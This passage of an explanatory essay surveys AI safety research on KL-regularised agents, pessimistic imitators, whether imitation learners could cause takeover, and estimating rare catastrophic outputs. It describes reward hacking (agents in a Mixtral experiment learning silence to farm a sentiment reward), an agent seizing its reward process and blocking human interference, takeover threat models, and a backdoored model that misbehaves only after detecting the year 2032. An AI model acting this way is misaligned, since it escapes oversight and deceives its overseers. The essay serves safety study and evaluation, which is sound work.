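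Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous. For example, an agent might secure it permanently by taking control of the process that assigns its reward and stopping humans from interfering. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so this goal adds little to Δ.

More training data helps very slowly. The number of human actions the imitator has seen affects Δ only because the simplest events become familiar, so an agent has to wait for a more complicated one. The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. There is always some easily described moment ahead, such as the billionth time step. An agent can imitate the human until then, using almost none of its KL budget, and use the rest afterwards.

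Limiting total variation distance instead is worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was nearly state of the art at the time. They set up a conversation in which the base version of Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent wrote a teacher's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

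The agent's base policy was also Mixtral. At first the experimenters used a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do. A low penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

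The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to reply with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. Both the 10-nat and 20-nat agents used most of their budget early, to establish the pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 10-nat agents could not completely enforce the silence.

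Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

When they retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, the average divergence per token halved. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. They recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

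The experiment also offers indirect evidence that the imitator was an inaccurate model of humans. If an agent always produces some pattern while staying within 10 nats of the imitator, the imitator must produce that pattern at least once in e^10, or about 22,026, attempts. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the human process, although it is within 10 nats of the imitator.

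Nobody counted such conversations in the training data, so this is a judgement. The inference also assumes that the agent always produces the pattern, which the 10-nat agents didn't. If 80% of an agent's conversations fit the pattern, the human rate would have to be below about one in 500,000 to put the agent more than 10 nats away. A rate that low is still believable for a teacher who stays silent throughout.

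The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with little divergence from the imitator's own predictions. It doesn't show that near-maximal reward is simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Mixtral and their training process are too weak to exhibit the full failure. Solomonoff induction also can't be computed. They treat it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded.

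### An imitator that never exceeds the human

As a remedy, they propose regularising to the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Suppose two hypotheses about the human have equal weight. One predicts that the human never presses the button, and the other that the human presses it 1% of the time. A Bayesian imitator averages the two predictions and presses the button 0.5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator gives pressing a probability of zero and not pressing a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% of the time, it asks the human what to do.

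The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and counts a hypothesis as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true human policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses forever. As long as it does, the imitator is no more likely than the human to take any given action.

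This restores a bound in terms of H(C). The imitator gives each token in a finished text at most the probability the human would, so the same is true of the whole text. The total probability of catastrophic texts is therefore at most H(C). If the developer discards every draft in which the imitator asks for help, and p is now the probability that a draft finishes without help and passes the test, then the probability that an accepted plan is catastrophic is at most H(C)/p.

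The same reasoning applies to training. Cohen and colleagues prove that any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the human, because lowering the probabilities in the denominator can only raise the divergence. A limit on the density ratio also carries over. However, a KL budget still allows the policy to often take an action that the human rarely takes, as it does when the base distribution is exact.

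One drawback is that requests for help can stop drafts from finishing. If the imitator asks for help on 0.1% of tokens, only 37% of 1,000-token drafts finish without a request. If finishing is independent of passing, p falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,700, and the bound for the running example rises from one in a million to 2.7 in a million. At 1% of tokens, only one draft in 23,000 finishes, and the bound rises to 2.3%. If the human answered, the draft could continue, but someone would have to be available whenever the imitator runs.

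Help requests become rarer with experience. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability goes to zero, though it may do so slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem but produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The guarantee also fails with probability up to δ, and when it fails, it may fail for every output. To keep the total risk near one in a million, the developer would need δ to be about that small. This requires a smaller α, which keeps more hypotheses in the leading set and makes the imitator query the human more often.

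Nobody has built such an imitator for language. The exact version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues call finding a practical approximation an open question. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important hypotheses. Several networks trained on the same data could easily share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass humans, and describe the goal as non-catastrophic, decently superhuman performance.

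### Are imitators safe by default?

The worst cases so far assume that an imitator's errors happen to be catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this is very unlikely for an advanced imitator. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, but training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from one.

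Cohen and Hutter then respond to six arguments for the opposite view. In one, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires choices about what to think about, so an imitator might contain a subroutine with the goal of predicting accurately. The subroutine might then try to control the world, because control would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. A model limited to those effects is simpler than one that includes effects on the outside world, and it explains the subroutine's experience equally well. The subroutine would therefore have no reason to think it could influence anything outside the computation.

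Paul Christiano gives another argument, which he considers possible but not necessarily likely to apply to real systems. An imitator might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a well-timed mistake to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some distribution over worlds, so a hypothesis that draws the data directly from that distribution, without the beings, should be simpler.

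This reply makes the dangerous hypothesis less plausible but doesn't establish how much less. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight, so the dangerous hypothesis would need about 30 more bits than its rival to have a billionth of its rival's weight. The training loss would hardly help to determine the weight, since a hypothesis with a small weight w need not have raised the loss at all if it has predicted everything correctly so far.

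Selection also weakens the main argument. An imitator that wrote a catastrophic plan once in a million attempts would be practically indistinguishable from a human, since an observer would have to read a million plans on average to find one. But with the developer's test, up to one selected plan in 1,000 could be catastrophic. "Very likely safe" may be precise enough for an imitator used without selection, but a developer who selects from its plans needs to know how likely a catastrophic one is.

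When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who agreed with its thesis objected that no human has ever controlled the world because none has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Another commenter answered that few people want that much power, and that a good imitator would acquire power gradually, as people do. The first commenter replied that gradual acquisition also reflects a lack of ability, and said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could.

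The objection matters most under selection, because developers select for ability. Suppose one human plan in 100 million would give its author enormous power, and one such author in ten would use it catastrophically. H(C) is then one in a billion, but a test that passes exactly those plans raises the probability of catastrophe to 10%. Even a perfect imitator would have this problem, because the human's good record came mostly from lack of opportunity.

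Cohen and Hutter consider imitators much less dangerous than agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible, and they suggest that regulators treat the two differently. An imitator under strong selection lies between the two, because its outputs still come from a model of humans but are selected for competence.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

If the developer can't get M(C) from the training loss or a general argument, they could try to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that M(C) is below one in a billion, they would have to examine about three billion plans and find none catastrophic. Checking only the selected plans takes less work. To show that fewer than one in a million of those is catastrophic, the developer would still have to generate three billion drafts, but would only examine the three million that pass the test. They then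 wouldn't need the 1/p bound, but they would have to start again with each new test.

Importance sampling can require far fewer samples. It draws outputs from an altered model Q that produces catastrophes more often, and counts each catastrophic output x with weight M(x)/Q(x). Suppose M writes one catastrophic text with probability one in a billion and Q writes it 10% of the time. Each appearance has a weight of one in 100 million, so the average over all samples is about one in a billion. The ideal Q is M conditioned on C. Every sample then has weight M(C), so one sample would be enough, but constructing this Q requires already knowing M(C).

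The method can also fail without warning. If Q makes only one kind of catastrophe common, and that kind accounts for 1% of M(C), nearly every estimate will be a hundred times too low. The average over infinitely many runs would still be correct, because another kind of catastrophe would very rarely appear with an enormous weight.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token when the input was a random sequence of tokens. The models had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples per model and input distribution, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates.

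A second approach estimates the probability without finding any example of the rare output. Wu and Hilton split each of a model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 observed states into about four billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. In principle, it could also work where searching is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, we can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the hash as random, even though we can't find an input that produces it.

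The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why the center wants such methods. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10^(−40), so no search would ever find a case. The paper proposes describing the distribution of a network's activity at one layer, for example as a normal distribution, and working out the distribution at each following layer until the last one gives the probability of catastrophe.

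Minimising a KL divergence is a natural way to fit the description at each layer, but it has the same weakness as a KL budget, because the divergence mostly reflects typical behaviour. A feature for lethality might matter greatly for catastrophes and hardly improve the fit. The researchers call finding a better measure a major open question, and report that their methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

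They hope above all to detect a model that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. A useful estimate would have to cover inputs that suggest the year is 2032, even if they are very rare among the inputs considered. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should do so far more often than one that could cause it only by accident.

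The 1/p bound needs the probability of a rare output for a fixed prompt, and recent work has moved closer to estimating it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) obtain the altered model by retraining the original to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the importance weights stable. The training uses a substitute score that changes gradually, so it doesn't need examples of the event. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For the appearance of particular tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

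Its estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within about a factor of 16 of the truth on average. An error of that size could turn the developer's one in a million into one in 63,000. This is far less damaging than an additive error, which could remove the guarantee. For comparison, Yang and colleagues report that the steering method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* was 10 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000.

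*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead approaches the event in stages. It adapts multilevel splitting, which can replace a one-in-a-billion event with nine successive events that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the rare output and generates variations of them. In small models, it often did better than Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal states when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A developer who relies on the 1/p bound has reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate of M(C) makes the guarantee false.

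Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also work in stages but sample only from the original model. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished texts are more likely to end in the event, and regularly shift computation towards those texts. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models.

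All these methods need a rule for deciding whether an output belongs to C. A program can check whether a token appears, but recognising a catastrophic plan is much harder, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges it doesn't know how to build a suitable detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless plan in a million would put the estimate near one in a million even if the true value were one in a billion. If it missed a whole class of catastrophes, the estimate would be too low, and more sampling would not correct it.

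The UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* lists measuring such probabilities as an open research problem. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the Alignment Research Center's current goal is to predict a network's outputs from its internal structure at least as accurately as sampling does. For a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, the method would have to be much more accurate than sampling, because a sample of ordinary size almost always gives an estimate of zero.
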